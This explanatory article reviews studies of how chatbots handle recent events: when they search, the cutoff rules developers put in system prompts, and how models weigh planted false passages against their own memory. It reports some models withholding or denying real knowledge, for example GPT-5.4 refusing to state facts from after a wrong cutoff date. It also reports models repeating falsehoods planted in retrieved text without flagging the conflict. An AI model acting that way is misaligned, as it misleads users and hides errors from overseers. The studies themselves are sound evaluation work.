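Needless searches were rare, and skipping them cost nothing in accuracy. Without search, every model scored at least 98.5% on the general-knowledge questions.

Mistral Small shows that a model can abstain without taking the obvious next step. It did not search on 152 of the 191 news questions with usable results, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information". When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. The researchers had told it to search only for current information or for obscure facts it didn't know, which may have discouraged it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 Fast received the same instruction and searched on 90% of the news questions. (GPT-5 mini never received it, owing to a fault in the test software, so its result isn't strictly comparable.)

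The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku are doubtful because Pathirage and Srijomkwan inferred its searches from the structure of its output and never confirmed that this method worked. The model apparently searched on 124 news questions and then abstained on 79 of them. In 31 of those abstentions, the stated reason was that the question referred to a "future" or "fictional" date, much as in Gemini 3's argument with Karpathy. The researchers suspect that the search results never reached the final answer, perhaps because the study limited output to 100 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash is missing from the table because the software recorded a search for every answer, whether or not the model had searched.

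GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored very well, partly because of how the questions were worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as "2025", "November" or "recent", compared with one of the 200 general-knowledge questions. The two models missed only 1–2% of the necessary searches when the question had a cue, but without one GPT-5 mini missed 18% and Grok 4 Fast 23%. Someone who has just heard some news has little reason to put a date in the question, so the higher figures are probably closer to what happens with breaking news.

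A missed search rarely led to a wrong answer in this test. GPT-5 mini skipped the search on 17 news questions and got only two wrong. But the format made guessing easier, because the correct answer was always among the options, or was meant to be. With search unavailable, the five models still answered between 23% and 57% of the news questions, and 69–79% of those answers were right. Many must have been good guesses. For example, Indian dealers quote gold by the 10 grams, so the unit in one question gave away which metal had fallen. In an open conversation, a chatbot has no list to choose from, so if it guesses, it has to invent the answer.

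Apart from some faulty ones, the questions also assumed real events, so a model that accepted every premise would have lost almost no points. One faulty question relied on a premiere on "Sunday, November 18, 2025", which was a Tuesday. The test therefore measures whether these systems search when they need to, but gives little evidence of how often they deny real events or accept imaginary ones. The models tested are also a year or more old, so the percentages are not reliable figures for current chatbots.

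### What developers tell their models

Developers also write instructions about recent events, and these have become quite specific. In its standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic tells the model to answer "the way a highly informed individual in May 2026 would" if talking to someone on today's date. This is a good remedy for the argument from silence, because an informed person from May who learned that it was now December would expect to have missed six months of news, and would not treat never having heard of an event as evidence that it didn't happen.

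Under the more detailed rules, when asked about a current officeholder, Claude gives the latest name it has, notes that this may be out of date and points the user to web search. It "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't verify. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), whose instructions are in English despite the title, contains the same rules and a stricter one against invention. If Claude has no real basis for a web address, figure, name or fact, it should say that it doesn't know "rather than guessing".

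Neutrality is sensible for most claims, but applied too literally, it would have Claude treat news of an alien landing in Paris with the same reserve as news of a mayor's resignation. A well-informed person from May would doubt the landing and say so. Under the instruction to answer like such a person, Claude can express that doubt as a judgement of likelihood, but not as knowledge of what happened.

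Anthropic evidently did not rely on the general rule for news about itself. It included a notice about the June 2026 suspension in Opus 5's instructions, specifying that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Willison thinks the notice is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. A notice like this works for one foreseeable question, but no company can write one for every event its users might mention.

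OpenAI's guidance puts more weight on searching. The October 2025 Model Spec lists the knowledge cutoff and "rapidly changing circumstances" among the causes of uncertainty, and says a model that lacks confidence should use a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. "That didn't happen" ranks last when the event is real, because it is a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't settle how sure a model must be before it answers, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it.

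One of the document's examples shows a good way to handle an unconfirmed premise. A user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. The approved reply describes reports of Acme's interest, offers possible reasons and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects a reply that accepts the premise and simply explains Acme's motives, as well as a vague one that dismisses everything as speculation.

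Another example is less successful. OpenAI says a model asked for Paraguay's population should search and report an estimate of about 6.97 million for January 2025. It marks the 2022 census figure of 6.11 million as wrong because the knowledge "is likely out of date". But the population can't plausibly have grown by 14% in two or three years, so most of the gap must come from a disagreement between the census and the United Nations data behind the estimate. The newer figure isn't necessarily better, and a model shouldn't learn from this example to prefer it.

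OpenAI has since revised the document, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The update of 18 August 2026 clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Being clear about limits can conflict with other priorities. In March 2026, OpenAI had promoted an update to GPT-5.3 Instant partly for reducing unnecessary caveats. Users dislike needless caveats, but a model that learns to omit them may also omit necessary ones.

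A model's instructions can also give the wrong cutoff date. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, cited its standing instructions and declined to "state reliably" any later facts. Another user got the model to give news from as late as June 2025 without a search. These are only two users' reports, but if they are right, the wrong date made the model withhold up to a year of knowledge.

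Models may not follow even correct instructions. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave, and found that they followed them inconsistently. Published instructions also cover only some products. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes current and earlier instructions for its consumer apps, but none for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A company that builds a chatbot on Claude has to write its own rules about recent events, and its customers may never see them.

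## When retrieved text contradicts the model's memory

Suppose the chatbot does search for news of the mayor, and the page it retrieves names the deputy as mayor, while its memory has the old mayor's name. The disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. If its developer has told it to trust its memory, it will miss the change, along with everything else that happened after its cutoff. If it has been told to trust the page instead, it will get the new mayor right, but it will also repeat a resignation that a careless website made up.

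Developers write rules for these conflicts. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* includes a sample prompt that tells the model to treat supplied text as "the absolute limit of truth". Google offers it for invented scenarios, where the model might otherwise fall back on real-world facts, but a developer could easily paste it into a news assistant. Anthropic gives similar authority to its notice about the June 2026 suspension, though it also tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search. Anthropic's guidelines for ordinary search results are on a list of unpublished instructions that Willison got from Claude.

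### How often a false document wins

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was an early study of the trade-off between resisting false documents and accepting correct ones. It tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other facts, first without a document and then with one. Some documents gave the right answer, and others gave an answer the researchers had changed. When GPT-4o's memory was right and the document wrong, it gave the document's answer 61% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When only the document was right, both models used it in about 90% of cases. The study included correct documents because a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on false ones.

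The models were more likely to reject absurd values in a document than plausible ones. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory (the reference answer was 30 mg). It still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg, but it answered 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg. This tendency offers little protection against errors in news, where a wrong death toll or name usually looks as plausible as the right one.

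Models also adopted the document's answer more often when they were less confident in their own. Wu and colleagues used this pattern to build a correction that keeps the answer from memory if the model's confidence in it ranks higher than its confidence in the answer from the document. The correction cut GPT-4o's rate of adopting false values by about two-thirds, but it also made the model keep a wrong answer from memory more often (8.5% of the time, up from 2%). Overall accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, so the correction helped on this mix of questions, but it would be a poor choice for news. On questions from Associated Press articles of March 2024, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time from memory and 97% of the time with the correct article.

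### FutureBench

Developers usually can't change what a model remembers, but they can change the prompt. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured how much the prompt matters, using 3,629 dated questions about notable events. Of these, 1,827 cover January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported cutoffs of the models tested on them, and 1,802 cover November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs.

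Gemini 3 Flash wrote three news-style passages of similar length for each question. One supports the right answer, one supports a specific wrong answer, and one doesn't contain enough information to answer. The false passage is a *distractor*, a retrieved document that supports a wrong answer because it is outdated, irrelevant or false. For example, on the question of whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department, the right answer is Xavier Becerra and the false passage gives Julian Castro.

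Each model first answered without a passage, which showed what it remembered. It then answered the same question with the same passages under different prompts. The Baseline prompt lets the model use both the passage and its memory, and tells it to give "the answer you believe is correct" if they conflict. The Verify prompt tells it to check first whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain. Gemini 3 Flash also marked the answers.

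The table shows how often each model, given a false passage, repeated the planted answer.

| Model | Pre-cutoff, Baseline | Pre-cutoff, Verify | Post-cutoff, Baseline | Post-cutoff, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
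| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

Under Baseline, GPT-5.1 resisted more than half of the falsehoods about older events, but very few about events after its cutoff. The Verify prompt made every model worse on the older events. o4-mini answered Becerra from memory and still did so under Baseline when given the false passage, but under Verify it answered Castro.

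### Why the checking prompt backfired

Adding "check the passage first" to a prompt can cause errors, though the developer presumably expects it to reduce them. Under the Verify prompt, the model must decide whether the passage has enough evidence, whether it is relevant and whether it contradicts itself. A well-written false report passes all three checks. The prompt then makes the passage "the primary basis for your decision", so the model overrides a correct memory that it would have relied on under Baseline. The model may still use its memory to catch "obvious contradictions", but a report that Castro is health secretary isn't obviously wrong.

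Lai and Huang ran a third prompt, Passage-first, on 902 of the post-cutoff questions to separate the effect of the check from that of the priority rule. The prompt tells the model to prefer the passage but doesn't ask for a check. It raised adoption of the falsehood in all five models tested, including from 82.3% to 97.3% in o4-mini. Verify lowered o4-mini's rate only to 95.6%. For Llama 4 Maverick, the priority rule added 6 points and moving to Verify removed 17.5, so the model adopted the falsehood less often than under Baseline. The prompts differ in other wording too, so these figures don't measure the check alone, but they suggest that checking helps to some extent and that the priority rule caused the increase in adoption.

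With the Verify check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped repeating the falsehood on 247 post-cutoff questions, but it abstained on 243 of them and answered only four correctly. It also abstained more often when the passage was true. Its accuracy on true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%, while the rate at which it repeated falsehoods fell less, from 71.6% to 60.9%. For all six models, Verify removed more right answers on true passages about post-cutoff events than wrong answers on false ones. Because the models rejected true reports at least as readily as false ones, the check made them more cautious in general rather than better at detecting falsehoods.

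The true passages may have been part of the problem. A model that knows nothing about an event should follow a true passage and a false one equally often. But under Baseline, DeepSeek-V3 repeated 93.4% of the planted answers on post-cutoff questions and only 82.7% of the correct ones. Gemini may have stated the false answers more plainly because its task was to assert them, or it may have marked them more leniently. The automatic checks on the passages looked only for the words of the answer. No human reviewed the marks, though a second model agreed with 92% of a sample of 200. Clearer false passages might also explain the oddest result. On 186 older questions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly under Baseline, but under Verify it abstained when given the true passage and repeated the falsehood when given the false one.

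Two other checking prompts harmed o4-mini less than Verify did, but both still left it worse off than Baseline. The longer one raised adoption from 82.3% to 93.0%. The shorter one raised it to 89.5%, even though it lets the model fall back on its memory if the passage looks unreliable. Under that prompt, a passage that seems reliable still overrides the model's memory, so the prompt contains a milder form of the same priority rule.

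### Telling the model to trust itself

Another prompt reverses the priority, warning the model that the passage may be "deliberately misleading" and that its own knowledge takes precedence. This worked well on older events. On 552 questions, GPT-5.1 had answered correctly under Baseline but repeated the falsehood under Verify. With the warning, it answered 546 of them correctly. Across the five models, the warning restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost this way, and accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of Baseline.

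Those percentages exclude falsehoods that a model had already adopted under Baseline. Even with the warning, GPT-4.1 mini repeated the planted answer on 53.5% of the older questions it could answer correctly without a passage, down from 74.1%. For GPT-5.1, the figure fell from 33.1% to 12.9%. So the warning works well for a model that already tends to keep its correct answer when a passage contradicts it, but only partly for other models.

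Lai and Huang tested the warning on post-cutoff events only with o4-mini, which still adopted 75.2% of the falsehoods, compared with 82.3% under Baseline. This is about what one would expect, because without a passage the models answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of the post-cutoff questions correctly. Some of those correct answers were older facts or dates fixed in advance, such as the end of Microsoft's support for Windows 10. The prompt tells the model to use the passage "cautiously" when it knows nothing about the topic, which can lead it to abstain more often but gives it no way to find the correct answer.

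With a gentler prompt to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and prefer that knowledge if the passage seems wrong, o4-mini dropped to 69.0%, the lowest figure of all. But nobody measured how the prompt affected answers when the passage was true, so it may have made those answers worse.

A model's memory isn't always reliable, even for facts from before its cutoff. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on who held various positions, and found cases where the model could produce the newer name but preferred the outdated one. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer name in 61–81% of these cases. The researchers' method for spotting such conflicts in advance worked little better than chance. A prompt that tells a model to trust its knowledge may therefore lead it to give an outdated name even when the retrieved page has the right one.

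### One passage and no second search

FutureBench tests models under simpler conditions than a working search assistant faces. Each model saw one passage, written by another model, with no outlet, author or link to judge it by, and could not search again to check it. Real searches also return several pages, which may contradict one another, and somebody may have planted one of them. The adoption rates therefore measure how a model responds to a single anonymous report, not how often chatbots mislead their users.

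The models are also out of date. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested some newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on 450 settled facts, mostly about films and books, rather than on news. When a single false sentence came before the question, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, Claude repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% if the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. Many of the facts were obscure, and the two models knew only 52% and 62% of them, so following the sentence was often sensible. But they followed it almost as often for the best-known subjects.

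On a smaller set of 100 questions, the prompt told the models to answer from their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Adoption of the false sentence fell to 6% for GPT-5.5 and 8% for Claude, but DeepSeek-V3 still followed it 71% of the time. Newer models thus seem very willing to obey whichever rule the prompt contains, so the choice of rule matters more. This test did not show that GPT-5.5 or Claude could decide for itself when to rely on the document and when to rely on its own knowledge.

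### How fact-checking models weigh evidence

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, the June 2026 study that included the Myanmar election claim, found many cases in which models did not give in to the text they retrieved, although the results so far might suggest that they give in to almost any text. Seven models judged whether claims were true or false. The claims were 10,866 older ones from fact-checking collections and 3,995 true ones about events of 2024 and 2025, later than every model's cutoff.

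Each model first judged a claim several times without evidence, and the researchers counted the model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. For older claims, a model with the right verdict then saw false evidence, which GPT-4o had made by altering the real evidence. A model with the wrong verdict saw the real evidence. For recent events, the researchers kept only the claims that the model had wrongly rejected and showed it the real evidence.

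The table gives the results for five of the models when they had been confident.

| Model | Kept a right verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict on an older claim | Corrected a wrong verdict on a recent event |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% | 95% |

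No model scores highly in every column, as a good fact-checker would. GPT-4o-mini changed 60% of its confident correct verdicts when shown false evidence, but only 25% of its confident wrong verdicts when shown real evidence. A language model wrote the false evidence, as in FutureBench, and its text may have been clearer than the real evidence, some of which was garbled.

Llama scored 95% on recent events, but all of those claims were true, so a model that accepted anything with evidence attached would have scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite problem. Even when given the evidence, it still rejected 71% of the true claims it had confidently denied, so a search would not have fixed its denial of real events.

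The results probably differ from FutureBench's because the tasks differ. FutureBench asked open questions and supplied a passage written to answer them. Here a model had to reverse its verdict on a claim it was inclined to reject, using evidence from Wikipedia's references that wasn't always conclusive. The evidence for the Myanmar claim, for instance, didn't establish the polling day. How much a model relies on a page therefore depends on the form of the question as well as on the model, so a developer can't determine it from one benchmark.

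Good memory also does not predict good judgement of evidence. Without evidence, Qwen3-32B was right on 88% of the older claims and DeepSeek-V3 on 64%. After seeing false evidence, both were right on about 45%.

The study also tested several ways to make a model check its evidence, scoring each by average accuracy over true and false evidence, so guessing would score 50%. A prompt to judge the evidence's reliability before answering scored 55% with Llama 3 8B and 18% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A prompt to compare memory and evidence step by step scored 36% with Llama and 62% with Gemini. Scores far below 50% probably mean that many replies were unusable. A safeguard that helps one model can therefore badly hurt another, so a developer who changes models has to test it again.

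The researchers' own method doesn't ask the model for an opinion of the evidence. It runs the question five times with the evidence and five times without, and compares how much the answers vary. In each run the model gives a probability *p* that the claim is true. The uncertainty in that probability is its binary entropy, *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is one half. The instability of a set of runs is

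*D* = *H*(average *p*) − average *H*(*p*).

If every run gives the same probability, *D* is zero. If the evidence raises *D* by more than about 0.06 to 0.08, the method discards the evidence and keeps the answer from memory. In one example about school arrests, *D* was 0.001 without evidence and 0.224 with self-contradictory evidence, so the method kept the original verdict.

This method had the best overall accuracy for four of six models, but the scores were only 57–63%. It would probably help less with recent events, because it works by detecting when evidence confuses a model, and a fluent false report about something absent from the model's training data may not confuse it.

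### Choosing a rule by date

A rough calculation shows why a model can't always rely on the retrieved page or always rely on its memory. Let *m* be the share of questions the model answers correctly from memory, and *w* the share of retrieved pages that are wrong. If the model always follows the page, it is right 1 − *w* of the time. If it always follows its memory, it is right *m* of the time. The page is more reliable whenever *w* is less than 1 − *m*.

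GPT-5.1 correctly answered 78% of FutureBench's older questions from memory, so on those it should prefer a retrieved page only if fewer than 22% of pages are wrong. It correctly answered only 4.6% of the post-cutoff questions, so on those it should prefer the page unless more than 95% of pages are wrong. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad and ignores abstention, but the gap is so wide that refinements would hardly change the conclusion.

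A sensible prompt would tell the model to rely on its memory for facts that were settled well before its training cutoff, and on the retrieved page for later ones. The answer to "Who won the 2019 election?" won't change, but "Who is the mayor?" is always about the present, so the model should use the page even if the mayor it remembers had been in office for years. The page can still be wrong, so the answer should attribute the news to it rather than state it as fact.

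An overseer shouldn't expect the model to point out the conflict. Lai and Huang retested o4-mini on 31 post-cutoff questions where it had replaced a correct answer with a false one. They asked it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage, and then answer. It repeated the false answer on 27 of them, without mentioning its earlier answer or any disagreement. Asking the same question with search switched off is more informative. If the fact is old and the two answers differ, someone should check the page. For an event after the cutoff, the answer from memory will be missing or outdated whether the page is right or wrong, so the overseer has to compare the page with another source.

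## Working out which report still holds

Comparing pages is hard because old reports stay online after the facts change. A search for the mayor can return pages from before the resignation, pages about it and pages written since, all accurate when published. To choose between them, a model needs *temporal reasoning*. It has to put the reports in order and distinguish the date of an event from the date of a page that mentions it. It also has to work out what "latest" or "current" refers to and detect when one report replaces another.

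### Four reports and one mayor

For example, a user asks on 15 May who the city's current mayor is, and the search returns four pages.

| Date on page | Source | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | City website | Mayor Reyes opened the new bridge yesterday. |
| 3 March | Local newspaper | Reyes resigned on Monday. Her deputy, Birch, will serve as mayor until a successor takes office. |
| 21 April | Local newspaper | The council elected Novak as mayor last night. She takes office on 1 May. |
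| 12 May | Hotel guide | The city, whose mayor is Birch, has 40 hotels. |

The right answer is Novak, although the newest page, a hotel guide, names Birch. "Current" means as of 15 May, the day of the question, and Novak had been in office for two weeks by then. The April report replaces the March one because, according to the March report, Birch would hold the job only until a successor arrived. The hotel guide doesn't report any event. Somebody probably wrote its sentence about Birch in March and updated the hotel count in May, which put a new date on the whole page.

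The newest page can mislead even when it is accurate. If the user had asked on 25 April, the newest page would have been the newspaper's report of Novak's election, but Birch remained mayor for another six days.

The answer is still uncertain, because Novak might have quit after a week and Birch might have returned, which would make the hotel guide right. A model can reasonably discount that possibility because the newspaper would have covered it, but this is another argument from silence, so it works only if the search would have found the story.

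### Tests of memory and tests of reasoning

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) began testing language models on each week's news before ChatGPT existed. Every Saturday it posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Over the first year, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 45% correctly from memory and 67% with articles from a Google search. The researchers also reviewed its written answers from the first six weeks. The search had not found what the model needed in 34% of cases, and the model had misread the articles in 13%, so finding the right page was then the larger problem.

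When Kasai and colleagues added the dates of the question and the articles to the prompt in that test, GPT-3's score with search rose from 65.9% to 69.3%. Without search, adding the question's date lowered the score from 45.8% to 39.7%, perhaps because GPT-3's training data contained no text with such a recent date.

*FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that include some about quickly changing facts and some with false premises. Its creators promised to keep the answers up to date.

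Both tests mainly measure memory when search is off. *NeoQA* (2025) extended the RealTime QA series to September 2024 and found that models answering from memory kept getting less accurate on later questions, though those questions may also have been harder. With search on, the tests measure searching, reading and reasoning together, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed.

Researchers have used invented events to test reasoning alone. *Test of Time* (2024), from Google, used artificial data that no model could have memorized. In *UnSeenTimeQA*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2024) wrote stories about packages traveling by truck and plane, then asked where a package was at a given time. GPT-4o scored 94% when the story gave the start and end of every event. It scored 43% when some events overlapped and the story gave only durations, so that the model had to infer the times. Its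 errors often came from treating two simultaneous loadings as one after the other. People scored 84% on a small sample of those harder questions. Everything in these stories is true, so they don't test whether a model can decide which of two reports to believe.

Real-world tests also go out of date, because a newer model may have learned the answers in training. Uddin and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4, without search, on 2023 questions from RealTime QA, FreshQA and a similar test. The version trained on data up to December 2023 scored between two and nearly three times as high as the one whose data ended in September 2021. It had seen the news in training, so it need not have reasoned any better. RealTime QA stopped adding questions in January 2024, so later models have the same advantage on the whole test.

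The other problem is that facts change. An answer key that names Birch as mayor is correct in March but out of date by May, so a model that correctly names the new mayor in May will be marked wrong.

### Answer keys that renew themselves

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by making a new test on demand. Its software, released in November 2025, collects the past day's articles from 29 news outlets. GPT-4.1 then writes five multiple-choice questions about each article, and a second prompt discards the ambiguous ones. A day's news yields about 2,000 questions for roughly $4.

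The largest Gemma, Llama and Qwen models scored 54–57% on the questions for 22 March 2025 without the articles, where guessing would score 25%. All but the smallest models scored around 95% when given the right article. A small Llama model scored 93.5% with the top three results of a simple keyword search over one day's news, and 91.2% when the search covered ten days.

That makes current news look easy once a search works, but the questions leave out much of the temporal reasoning. A typical one begins "As of February 26, 2025", so the model doesn't have to work out what "current" means. A single article contains the answer, so the model seldom has to choose between conflicting reports. Any error in the article would also carry over into the answer key. Human checkers compared a sample of answers with the source articles and found no errors, but nobody checked the articles against the facts.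 Li and colleagues warn that automatic collection could spread misinformation if an outlet publishes a false story or later retracts one.

In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced each stored answer with a short program. When the test runs, the program visits a chosen website, often an official one, and reads the current answer. The 320 questions, all in Chinese, cover topics such as weather, share prices and museum programs. In January 2026 the best of eight models scored 46.5%, and GPT-5.2 scored 41%.

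Some failures came from misreading "current". One question identifies a city by an institute founded there on 28 October 2025, then asks which exhibitions start "this month" at the city's museum. The test ran on 14 January 2026, but the model searched for October exhibitions. It had mistaken the last date it looked up for today's date, although its instructions gave the correct one. Zhou and colleagues attribute about 20% of more than 7,000 failures to mistakes about time, and 45% to poor searching.

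Clearer instructions about time helped somewhat. Adding a series of them to the prompt raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 16% to 30.6%. The evidence is weaker for a warning aimed at questions like the museum one. Models scored 40.4% on those questions with the warning and 40.2% without it five days earlier.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

A total score doesn't show whether a system missed the right page or found it but used another. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) introduces TREK, a set of tools for distinguishing the two failures.

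All 144 questions concern facts that change. Of these, 49 come from FreshQA and 31 from InfoDeepSeek, a test that requires several searches per question. The other 64 come from SealQA, whose writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed it.

A system can fail on such a question at several stages. The model may write a poor query, for instance with the wrong year. A sensible query may return no page with the answer. The search may return the right page along with misleading ones that lead the model to a wrong answer, which the researchers call *distraction*. Or the model may misinterpret the right page even when given no other page, perhaps by misreading a table, which they call an *interpretation* failure.

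After a wrong answer, TREK looks for the cause as follows:

1. It checks whether the reference pages, which support the correct answer, are among the search results. If they aren't, a language model looks for the same facts on the other pages that came back.
2. If the facts are missing, the language model judges the queries. Sensible queries mean the search failed, and poor ones mean the model did.
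3. The original model answers again with only the reference pages. If it is still wrong, the label is interpretation.
4. If it is right, it answers once more with the reference pages mixed in among the original search results. If it is now wrong, the label is distraction.

Suppose a system found all four pages about the mayor and answered "Birch". If it answers "Novak" when rerun with only the April report, TREK labels the original error as distraction. TREK does the reruns even when the search failed, so one wrong answer can have two causes. If the search succeeded and both reruns give the correct answer, TREK treats the original error as random. Two human reviewers checked 94 failures and agreed with nearly all of the labels.

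The table shows accuracy on all 144 questions, with each model set to a high level of reasoning. The last column covers only the SealQA questions.

| Model | Without search | With search | SealQA, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.4% | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 32.8% |
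| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% | 9.4% |

GPT-5.4's score of 48.6% without search seems high for facts that change so fast, but the model could have learned many of the answers in training. Only 21 of the questions refer to 2026, and its reported cutoff is the end of August 2025.

GPT-5.4's score with search depended heavily on the search tool. It scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, 41.0% with Tavily (a search service for AI systems) and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. The last two scores are lower than its score without search. Qwen3.8-27B improved with every tool. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-5.4 had more correct answers in memory to lose, since models often abandon a correct answer when a retrieved page contradicts it.

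Some of the answer keys were also out of date. When Hu and colleagues checked them by hand, changing facts accounted for 86% of the errors they found. The answer had changed in 76% of the errors, and the reference page no longer supported it in another 10%. They still scored against the original answers, so the table counts some correct answers as wrong.

Faulty answer keys may have had a large effect on the scores. GPT-5.4 had 43 answers marked wrong and Gemini had 51, but the statistics in the failure analysis imply that it covered only 18 and 26 of them. The difference is 25 for both models, as one would expect if the analysis left out the same questions for both because their keys were faulty. If so, GPT-5.4 was right on about 85% of the questions with sound keys. This is only a rough guess, because the analysis may have left out cases for other reasons.

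### Why finding the right page was not enough

The researchers found a mistake after retrieval in 89% of the GPT-5.4 failures they analyzed and in all of the Gemini failures. Only 28% and 23%, respectively, involved a bad query or a failed search. The figures overlap because a failure can have two causes. Most of the mistakes after retrieval were cases of distraction. The percentages are imprecise because they come from 18 GPT-5.4 failures and 26 Gemini failures, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

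Whenever a fact changes, pages that were once correct stay online, and they use the same names and words as the page that is correct now. A search good enough to find the April report on the mayor will usually find the March one as well. Even with better search, then, the model still has to work out which report is current.

This appears to contradict the RealTime QA results and those of Zhou and colleagues, where poor searching caused the most failures, but differences between the tests probably explain it. In RealTime QA, GPT-3 had to rely on articles from three outlets. The Chinese questions often need a live page, such as today's weather or a museum's listings, that a search engine may not have indexed yet. TREK's failure analysis covers the two best models, whose searches usually succeed, on questions that are mostly very hard. The weakest stage evidently depends on the system and the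 question, so TREK's finding doesn't necessarily apply to other searches.

TREK also counts a page as retrieved once its address appears in the search results, even if the model never opens it. Models often don't open the pages they find. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. On 8 August 2026 the researchers asked it whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It searched once, got 18 results, opened none and said yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March.

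In that study, Walters and colleagues tested seven model setups on facts that had changed after mid-February 2026. Most were simple facts that could be checked on a single page, and the models answered 86–95% of plain questions correctly. They gave outdated answers 6.4% of the time when they had read only the snippets (the short extracts on a search results page), and 1.3% of the time when they cited a page they had opened. Sports transfers were the worst category. The snippets were about as likely to contain a player's old club as the new one, and open models that relied on them gave outdated answers 20% of the time.

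Some of the errors that TREK labels distraction may therefore be failures to read. In a smaller experiment with 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 when it had to find the evidence itself, all without opening a page. It accepted none when the right page was pasted into the prompt.

However, reading the page doesn't prevent every error. Qwen3-8B still accepted eight of 49 claims when given the page. The researchers then estimated which answer the model favored at each stage of its internal processing. In the failures, the page did influence Qwen3-8B, which favored the new club for a while before switching to the old one in the last few stages.

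### More kinds of misleading page

Live search results change too quickly for a repeatable experiment, so TREK includes a second test with fixed documents. In earlier tests of this kind, almost all the distractors were outdated pages, so a model could pass by always choosing the newest document, a rule that fails on the hotel guide.

Besides outdated pages, Hu and colleagues added off-topic, republished and fabricated ones. Their examples concern the record for most Album of the Year wins at the Grammys. The outdated page, from before February 2024, lists two sound engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, as tied with four wins each. The off-topic page, from 2026, names Taylor Swift, who holds the record only among artists. The republished page repeats the old tie under a 2026 date. The fabricated page, which a language model made by changing a few words of a correct page, lists John Hanes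 with six wins.

The table shows GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy as the mixture grew more varied. The reference pages were always present, along with up to 20 distractors. The last column gives accuracy when the model first had to choose which documents to keep.

| Distractors | Accuracy | Points lost | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | – | – |
| Outdated | 64.6% | 6.3 | 62.5% |
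| Outdated and off-topic | 55.6% | 15.3 | 52.8% |
| All four kinds, sources shown | 43.1% | 27.8 | 57.6% |
| All four kinds, sources hidden | 34.0% | 36.8 | 43.1% |

Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash, the two open models in the test, lost 35 to 36 points in the hardest condition. The amount of text doesn't explain the losses, because every condition had a similar number of documents. On the SealQA questions, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well with 20 outdated distractors as with five, and the position of the right page made no clear difference.

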